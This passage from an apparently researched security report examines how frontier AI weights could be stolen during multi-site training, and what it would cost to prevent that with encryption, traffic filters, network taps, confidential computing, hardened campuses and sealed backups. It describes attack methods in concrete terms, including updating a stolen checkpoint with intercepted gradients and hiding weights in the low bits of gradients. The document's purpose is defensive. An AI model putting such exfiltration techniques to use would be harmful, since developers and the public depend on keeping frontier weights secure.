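| Restoring a failed site from another | The full training state | Everything needed to continue the run |

Gradients are the least useful of these to a wiretapper who starts with nothing. They reveal roughly how far each weight moves, but not its value. To reconstruct the model, the wiretapper would need the starting weights, the optimizer's settings and the gradients from every step. In a 90-day run with 10-second steps, they would have to record about 780,000 exchanges, or 3.1 million TB in each direction.

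The task is much easier for a thief who has stolen a checkpoint that includes the optimizer state. They can apply the later gradients to it and keep their copy roughly up to date. An old backup that would otherwise lose value as training continued could then give them the final pre-trained model.

A developer could restore a failed site from that site's own encrypted checkpoints instead of from another site. This would keep weights off a link that normally carries only gradients, though recovery might take longer.

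### Would low-communication training help?

Low-communication training, in which sites exchange results only occasionally, needs a much slower link, but even a slow link is fast enough for someone to steal the weights. The table compares some possible links for the example model with RAND's limits. It assumes 10-second training steps and, unless stated otherwise, 16-bit numbers.

| Link or limit | Average rate each way | Time to send the 1 TB version |
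|---|---|---|
| Exchange at every step | 3.2 terabits per second | 2.5 seconds |
| Each weight exchanged every 24 steps | 133 gigabits per second | 1 minute |
| The same, compressed to 4 bits per number | 33 gigabits per second | 4 minutes |
| Each weight exchanged every 1,000 steps | 3.2 gigabits per second | 42 minutes |
| RAND's SL5 limit, 50 GB per month | About 150 kilobits per second | 20 months |
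| RAND's suggested SL4 limit, 200 GB per year | About 50 kilobits per second | 5 years |
| RAND's SL3 example, 400 KB per hour | About 0.9 kilobits per second | 285 years |

Exchanging updates less often can't reduce training traffic to the amount a thief would need to send to steal the weights, because every round has to update all of them. Unless the developer compresses the updates very heavily, each round sends roughly as much data as the model contains, and a training run needs many rounds.

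*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* argues that a bandwidth limit might discourage distributed training if it made each exchange of gradients take 10 hours, but that a thief could easily wait 10 hours to steal a frontier model.

The problem remains even for the small sites that Rahman studied, which needed less than 40 megabits per second. At 40 megabits per second, a 4-bit copy of the 160-billion-weight model in his scenario would take about four and a half hours to transfer.

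Less traffic between sites makes other defenses easier to implement. A developer would need far fewer encryption devices for 33 gigabits per second than for 3.2 terabits per second. It could also record all the traffic for later inspection, storing about 360 TB per day in each direction instead of 35,000 TB. If the sites exchanged results only every few hours, staff could physically disconnect the link between exchanges.

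If someone can read the traffic, the original DiLoCo is safer than Decoupled DiLoCo because it sends only changes to the weights. An eavesdropper who already had a stolen checkpoint could still use those changes to update it.

### Encrypting the link

Encrypting several terabits per second doesn't require new technology. Epoch AI assumes that an optical channel carries 800 gigabits per second and that a pair of fibers carries 64 channels, so the example link would need four channels.

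Microsoft encrypts Azure traffic between its data centers with MACsec, a standard that network hardware can apply without slowing the traffic. Microsoft says MACsec is designed to stop even an attacker who physically inserts equipment into the line. Microsoft's *Double encryption* describes a second layer, TLS, the protocol that protects websites, but it isn't clear that TLS would cover the traffic between chips in a training run.

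These are general policies for Azure. When Microsoft announced the AI WAN that connects its Fairwater sites, it described the network's speed and resilience, but not its encryption, key handling or physical protection. The network probably uses MACsec, since the Azure policy applies whenever customer traffic leaves premises that Microsoft controls. But MACsec encrypts traffic only from one network device to the next. Any router between Wisconsin and Atlanta would decrypt the traffic and encrypt it again, so the router's location needs strong protection too.

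The draft SL5 standard requires the developer to encrypt traffic between facilities at least twice, using devices from different suppliers, one after the other. If one device has a flaw or a hidden back door, the other layer still protects the traffic. Each device must be certified to Level 3 of FIPS 140-3, a US government standard. Level 3 includes protection against physical tampering.

Governments have unknowingly used rigged encryption equipment before. RAND cites the CIA's "Minerva" operation, in which the agency secretly co-owned the Swiss company Crypto AG and read messages sent on its machines.

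Double encryption would be affordable for the example link. If each device handled 100 gigabits per second, the developer would need 32 devices per layer at each end, or 128 in total. The developer would also need spares, because synchronous training would stop if the link failed. Thiergart and colleagues haven't settled how to provide backups for encryptors that block all traffic when they fail.

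The draft also doesn't settle whether commercially certified devices are strong enough. The National Security Agency approves a higher grade, known as Type 1, but only the government and its contractors can get it. For now, the draft doesn't allow even double-encrypted links between weight enclaves.

Neither layer helps if a thief has both keys. The draft requires AI chips in the enclaves to store their keys in a separate secure component that the host computer can't read. It also stresses that important key operations should need approval from two people. A developer can limit the damage from a stolen key by changing keys often, but a key used for just one minute would still cover six steps of the example run, which is enough to expose the whole model with FSDP across sites.

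### Guarding the cable

The draft requires encryption, hardened conduit, and cables with alarms for enclave traffic that leaves a secured area. Standard rules for rooms that handle intelligence secrets require this physical protection only for unencrypted traffic.

Physically protecting the cable is practical on a campus but not over hundreds of miles. At Epoch AI's estimate of $53,000 per kilometer, just burying ordinary fiber for 700 miles would cost about $60 million. Alarms also help little unless guards can reach the cable quickly. Inside secured areas, the draft gives guards 5 or 15 minutes to respond, depending on how staff store the material. The developer would need about two dozen guard posts for guards driving at 60 miles per hour to reach any point on a 700-mile route within 15 minutes.

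A cheaper option is to look for signs of tampering. An optical splitter diverts some of the light, so a developer could investigate any unexplained loss of signal. But a wiretapper who already had the encryption keys could copy the full weights within seconds if the traffic included them. Encryption therefore has to provide nearly all the secrecy on a long route, while physical protection mainly makes tapping and sabotage harder.

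### Filtering and recording the traffic

Encryption doesn't prevent someone inside a site from sending the wrong data. The link could also give an intruder at one site a way into the other. For SL4, RAND recommends putting simple, specialized hardware at every external connection. The hardware can't run arbitrary programs and accepts only a few kinds of request. A similar filter on a training link could allow only fixed-size gradient messages, sent on a fixed schedule between approved machines.

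Such a filter would stop an intruder from opening a login session at the other site or copying files to it. It would also make extra traffic easy to spot, because the developer knows how much data each step should produce. But it couldn't reliably distinguish gradients from weights, since both are long lists of 16-bit numbers.

A thief could exploit this by hiding weights inside the gradients. If they replaced the least significant bit of each gradient, every step would carry 250 GB of hidden data in each direction. The 1 TB version of the model would cross the link in four steps, or 40 seconds, probably with little effect on training. The thief would also need someone who could read the traffic at the other end or along the route. With ordinary data parallelism, an accomplice at the other site could steal the weights there instead. Hiding weights in the gradients would be more useful if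 the sites trained the model as a pipeline, where the other site has only some of the layers, or if a wiretapper had the encryption keys.

Network taps copy traffic or record evidence about it. The most detailed cost estimates are in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, nacicankaya's research note on how countries could check each other's compliance with AI agreements. The proposed taps use programmable chips to record the time of each message and a hash of its contents, a short fingerprint that changes if the data changes. Stock exchanges already use similar equipment, and one German network card with this kind of chip is approved for NATO SECRET networks.

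Tapping all outside traffic at a data center with 200,000 AI chips would cost $885,000, according to the note's estimate, or about 0.01% of the data center's cost. That estimate allows for 60 terabits per second, nearly 19 times what the example link carries in each direction. At the same prices, the parts for tapping the example link in both directions would cost about $94,000.

Larger runs would cost much more to monitor. In Epoch AI's scenario with 23 sites and a 72-trillion-weight model, neighboring sites exchange 6 petabits per second in each direction. The parts for tapping one such link would cost about $177 million, while Epoch AI estimated that the entire network would cost $410 million without taps. For traffic between chips inside a data center, nacicankaya estimates that monitoring would account for 0.2% to 1.5% of the total cost and expects monitors to examine only random samples.

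Checking hashes is also harder than recording them. To confirm that a message contained the right gradients, the developer would have to repeat the calculation and get exactly the same numbers, because even one changed bit produces a different hash. Small differences in how chips round or order their calculations can prevent an exact match. Storing samples of the gradients would allow approximate comparisons. With either method, a check run hours later can only reveal a theft that has already happened.

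### Confidential computing across many chips

Confidential computing protects data while a chip is using it. The chip decrypts the data only inside a protected area that the rest of the machine can't read. According to elsiejang1's *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, graphics chips, the main type used for AI, have supported it only since 2023. In 2024, RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that it was important, though it wasn't yet ready for routine use.

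In a multi-site run, a chip in Wisconsin would encrypt its gradients before they left the chip, and only an approved chip in Atlanta could decrypt them. The chips would check each other's identity and software before exchanging anything. Someone who controlled a router, a host computer or even both link encryptors would still see only encrypted data, so the developer would have to trust far fewer people and machines.

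Current chips don't fully provide this protection. Thiergart and colleagues note that NVIDIA's Blackwell chips depend on the host computer's processor for some of their protection, and that commercial designs aren't meant to stop physical attacks. An intruder might also leak the weights by combining approved operations. Ascend-CC, a research design from 2024, removes the dependence on the host processor and checks the order of operations. Adding security features to chips takes years, and the draft leaves open whether suitable ones will be ready in time for SL5.

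Published work has also focused more on running finished models than on training them. For example, the security company Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote RAND's 2024 report, has published a paper with Anthropic on confidential inference.

Confidential computing can also make monitoring harder. If only the AI chips have the keys, a filter or tap on the link can't read the traffic. It can still check the size, timing and destination of each message, but the developer would have to rely on the chips to send gradients and not weights.

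## Could frontier training stay at one or a few hardened sites?

For the next year or two, a single campus could supply enough power for even the largest training runs. By 2030, the largest runs may need several campuses, although five very big ones would supply enough power for most of the range forecasters expect. Security may be a tighter limit than power, because a site that can resist state-level theft takes years to plan and build.

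### How much power does one run need?

The usual measure of an AI data center's size is its electrical power, which limits how many chips it can run. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), the largest in November 2026 was Amazon's campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, which Anthropic uses. Its computing equipment could draw about 1.04 gigawatts (GW), more than the average demand of the city of San Diego. SpaceX's Colossus 2 came second with 0.95 GW, although Epoch AI estimates that it has more computing capacity. The largest planned campus is Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, which should reach 2.26 GW by mid-2028. Epoch AI expects about 80% of these estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

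Individual training runs use much less power. In August 2025, S&P Global reported that frontier runs drew about 0.10 to 0.15 GW each, in its coverage of *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a study by Epoch AI and the American energy research institute EPRI. Epoch AI expected demand to grow by a factor of 2.2 to 2.9 per year, so the largest runs would need 4 to 16 GW by 2030. The table applies those growth rates to the years in between.

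| Date | Largest single campus | Largest training run |
|---|---|---|
| November 2026 | 1.04 GW | 0.3 to 0.6 GW |
| Mid-2028 | 2.26 GW (planned) | 0.9 to 2.8 GW |
| 2030 | No firm figure | 4 to 16 GW |

One campus therefore has more than enough capacity today, and Fairwater Wisconsin could hold most of the runs in the forecast range for 2028. It is less clear whether one site will be enough after that. Epoch AI found that the record for a single site had doubled every ten months since mid-2024, or grown about 2.3 times per year, which is near the bottom of the range for training runs. At that pace, the largest campus would reach 3.6 GW by mid-2028. Known plans fall short of that, though developers may yet announce bigger campuses. Epoch AI also didn't model in detail whether anyone could supply 4 to 16 GW for one run, so the runs may turn out smaller than forecast.

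A developer rarely has a whole campus for one run. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data centers near you* (2026), a map based on Epoch AI's records, lists Anthropic as a user of Colossus 2 alongside the site's owner. Developers also need chips for other work. In 2025, Epoch AI estimated that training, experiments and customers' requests each used roughly a third of AI's power. A developer could free most of a campus for training by moving experiments and customers' requests elsewhere, but only if it had other capacity for them.

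### Microsoft's reasons for spreading out

Microsoft cites land and power as reasons for spreading the work over several locations, which it describes as "at this point necessary". Mark Russinovich said that training the newest models takes "not just one datacenter, not two, but multiples of that".

Microsoft counts reinforcement learning, evaluation and synthetic data generation as parts of training. Much of that work can run at separate sites without very fast links, so Russinovich's remark doesn't show that pretraining needs more than one site. But Microsoft designed the network for models with hundreds of trillions of weights, at least 100 times as many as in the 2-trillion-weight example. If it trains such models, one campus may well be too small.

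Microsoft probably built at two sites because waiting for one campus to grow would have taken longer. In November 2026, AIAIAI.FYI listed 0.64 GW for the Atlanta site and 0.37 GW for Wisconsin, which together is slightly less than New Carlisle's capacity. By 2028, Wisconsin alone should have more than twice that total.

### Epoch AI's 23-site design

Epoch AI worked out how a developer could train on 10 GW across 23 sites if no single location could supply that much power. In this scenario, a 4,800 km fiber network connects the data centers, each near a gas power plant with roughly 0.3 to 0.8 GW of spare capacity. The run lasts about 100 days and uses 100 times as much computing as Grok 4's training.

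The network would cost $410 million, with about $290 million going to fiber and the rest to switches. The buildings would cost about $90 billion and the chips another $150 billion, so the network would add less than 0.2% to the total. Epoch AI doubts that these particular plants could spare that much power, and its budget doesn't include the cost of hardening 23 sites.

Epoch AI still expects developers to prefer a single campus where they can get one. Training across several sites adds long network links that can fail, needs more complicated software, and requires permits from several states. A single campus can also run any training method, including future ones that may need faster connections than long-distance fiber provides.

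The arguments for spreading training across sites are mostly about the electricity grid. Requests to connect more than 0.2 GW take over 55 months to process. Utilities hesitate to build for one very large customer that might go bankrupt, and even the highest-capacity American transmission corridors carry only 6 to 7 GW over long distances. Epoch AI predicted that developers would build single sites of up to about 1 GW, and that clusters above 10 GW would combine sites of a few hundred megawatts to a few gigawatts each. One site, New Carlisle, has already passed 1 GW.

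The size of each site makes a large difference to security because it determines how many sites a run needs. A 10 GW run would need 23 sites like those in Epoch AI's design, but only four like Fairwater Wisconsin, which should draw about 2.7 GW, including cooling, when complete. Two to five campuses of that size would supply 5.4 to 13.6 GW, which covers most of the range forecast for 2030.

### Ways to keep complete weights at few sites

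Suppose a developer wants to do Epoch AI's 10 GW, 100-day run on campuses of 2.7 GW each. The table assumes that training speed is proportional to power and ignores delays on the links.

| Arrangement | Sites with complete weights | Days to finish |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's original design | 23 | 100 |
| One campus | 1 | 368 |
| Four campuses | 4 | 100 |
| 23 sites for the first 90% of the computing, then one campus | 23, then 1 | 127 |
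| Layers divided among four campuses | None | 100 |

Training at one campus would require a much longer run or a smaller model. Many runs already last more than 100 days, and Epoch AI expected their length to grow by only 10% to 20% per year, because AI methods improve so quickly that developers want to start again with better ones. Few developers would accept a run of 368 days. A larger campus would solve the problem. Epoch AI notes that the company Crusoe has designed a Wyoming data center to start at 1.8 GW and eventually reach 10 GW, which would be enough for the whole run.

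A developer could split training across two to five equally secure campuses, but it would have to bring every campus up to the same standard first, so the slowest construction project would determine when training starts. If the developer starts early, thieves can target the unfinished site. Because the campuses also need fast links, RAND's levels and the draft SL5 standard would allow this arrangement at SL3 but not at higher levels.

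**A developer could spread early pretraining across many ordinary sites and finish the run at one hardened campus.** The handover only requires copying the training state into the campus, so the campus doesn't need a fast outgoing link. The added time depends on how much work is left. The last tenth of the computing would take 37 days on one campus instead of 10. If reinforcement learning and other late stages made up a third of the computing and all ran on the campus, the whole run would take 189 days instead of 100.

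An earlier handover gives better protection. If the handover came after 90% of the computing, the 23 outlying sites would already hold a valuable late checkpoint, so the developer would mainly be protecting whatever the last stages add.

The developer could also base the handover on the model's capabilities, testing it regularly and moving it before it reached the threshold at which the draft SL5 standard would apply. This requires a safety margin, because if a test came late, 23 sites would already hold a model that needed SL5 protection. Nevo proposes small secure facilities that could take in a model whose importance became clear only after training. Moving the model there would protect it from then on, but wouldn't undo an earlier theft.

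A developer could also give outlying sites less than the whole model. If it splits the layers among sites, no site holds the complete weights, but testing is slower and the developer has to make sure that no backup combines the layers. An easier option is to send outlying sites only work that doesn't need the frontier weights, and there is plenty of it. Epoch AI finds that AI companies use many times as much computing on experiments, dead ends and unreleased models as on final training runs.

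Some of that work can't move because it studies the frontier model itself, and an unreleased model can be as dangerous as a released one. Small experiments with new training methods don't need valuable weights, but they can reveal research ideas, so outlying sites that handle secret research would need strong protection even if they never received the weights.

Under any of the other arrangements, the developer can also delete copies of the weights when the run ends. To do this, it keeps a list of every device that receives weights and encrypts all the disks. After the run, it cuts power to the chips, destroys the encryption keys and wipes or shreds the disks. Destroying a disk's only key makes everything on it unreadable at once.

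Proving the deletion to an outsider is harder. Thiergart and colleagues want AI chips to support remote attestation, in which a chip uses a built-in key to sign a statement of its identity and the software it is running. An inspector could use this to check that a machine had run approved erasure software, but it wouldn't show whether somebody had copied the weights beforehand. To check for earlier copies, the inspector would need records of all copying and outgoing traffic since the training run began, so the developer has to arrange to keep them before training starts. Even these records couldn't rule out a theft that bypassed the logging.

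### What hardening costs

Nevo estimates that full-scale SL5 facilities would cost tens of billions of dollars, but doesn't separate the extra cost of security from the rest. An ordinary data center of this size costs about as much. By Epoch AI's figures, 1 GW of computing equipment costs about $20 billion to buy and $12 billion to house.

Prices for secure government rooms give a rough idea of the extra construction cost, because the draft SL5 standard bases its building rules on the requirements for those rooms. The trade magazine Area Development puts the prices at $350 to $1,000 per square foot. At that rate, 2 million square feet of secured space would cost $0.7 billion to $2 billion, compared with about $27 billion for the buildings of a campus with Fairwater Wisconsin's planned capacity. Data halls may be more expensive to secure than offices, because many more cables and cooling pipes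 pass through their walls. The estimate also leaves out guards, vetted staff and trustworthy equipment.

Construction costs of this kind depend mainly on floor area, so splitting the same chips among four campuses wouldn't quadruple them, although it would quadruple the cost of guards and secure entrances.

AI Lab Watch, a blog that follows AI companies' safety practices, suggests that reaching SL5 in less than about two years would probably be prohibitively expensive. The estimate is based on impressions from conversations with security specialists, but it fits the SL5 Task Force's target of 2028 or 2029. A developer that began now would finish around the time the biggest campuses under construction are due to be completed.

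It would therefore help if developers could upgrade those campuses. Thiergart and colleagues warn that developers can't add the slowest security measures at short notice. In *America's Superintelligence Project*, Jeremie and Edouard Harris want a new data center with security built in from the start. But they also recommend funding upgrades to existing sites as experiments, and accept that some would fail. Nevo thinks no existing facility could both make full use of frontier models and defend them against the most capable states, and calls for a study of which facilities are worth upgrading.

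Some security measures are probably easier to add to an existing site than others. A developer can add guards, cameras and better locks fairly quickly. Adding continuous shielding around a working data hall would be much more disruptive. Security features built into the chips take years to design, but developers replace chips more often than buildings, so an old site could get them with its next generation of hardware.

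The biggest drawback may be slower research. AI Lab Watch argues that this is the main reason SL5 is burdensome, and that a company adopting it alone would fall behind its competitors. In *Security*, Lisa Thiergart said that dividing up information as strictly as government programs do would have "prohibitive productivity costs". She also doubted that leading engineers would move to a data center in the desert. The draft standard addresses the relocation problem by allowing secured offices in places such as San Francisco to join the isolated network.

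None of these sources estimates how much research would slow down. Most of the slowdown would come from rules about who may see what and which programs may run, and those rules would apply whether there was one site or four. Having fewer sites therefore saves money and staff but not much of the researchers' time.

### Sabotage and sealed backups

The strongest security argument for a second site is that somebody could disable the first. The Harrises toured an AI data center with former special forces operators, who thought an attack costing $20,000 to $30,000 could shut down a $2 billion facility. Asked how long repairs would take, the site's security lead answered, "A year? Six months at least." Some critical parts have waiting lists of several years. The Harrises redacted the method, so outsiders can't check the estimate. They also say cheap additions to the building would block the simplest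 versions of the attack.

On March 1, 2026, Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates, and a third in Bahrain was damaged the same morning. Amazon reported structural damage and disrupted power, according to Fortune (2026). RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* describes significant disruption to financial, business and consumer services in the region. An attacker who can reach two countries in one morning could also hit two training sites in the same region, so a second site wouldn't help much unless it was far from the first.

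Losing a site for six months could be disastrous in a close race. Thiergart warned that a developer sabotaged just as AI began to automate AI research might never catch up. The American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) calls for more data centers, partly for redundancy.

A developer can get most of that redundancy by sending sealed backups to a second site instead of training there. A sealed backup is an encrypted checkpoint that nobody at the site has the key to open. For the 2-trillion-weight example, couriers could deliver the 28 TB training state on encrypted drives every day. If an attack destroyed the main site, the developer would lose little more than a day of training, or about 1% of a 90-day run.

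The backup's encryption key has to be stored as carefully as the drives. If the only copy of the key is at the main site, an attack that destroys the site also destroys the key, and the backup can't be decrypted. If the only copy is at the backup site, a thief can take it along with the drives. The developer could divide the key between trusted people at other locations, so that no one person could decrypt the backup.

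A power failure may set a training job back by only seconds or minutes of computing, according to the consultancy Analysys Mason (2026). After a serious attack, however, a backup wouldn't replace destroyed chips, so the developer would need another site with enough chips to continue.

That second site could be a hardened campus that normally does work without the frontier weights. After an attack, the developer would stop that work, open the backup and resume training. This might take a few days, which is a short delay compared with a six-month outage. If both sites had been training live, the surviving one could carry on almost immediately at reduced speed. The developer still has to pay for a second hardened site, but that site holds readable weights only after an attack. If the developer leaves the second site unhardened to save money, it will have to choose between waiting for repairs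 and training somewhere less secure.

Sealed backups are also a better defense against hidden sabotage than live training at a second site. If an intruder tampers with the gradients at one site, synchronous training averages the corrupted gradients into the weights at every site. The developer can restart from a backup made before the tampering, provided it has kept old backups as well as the newest one.
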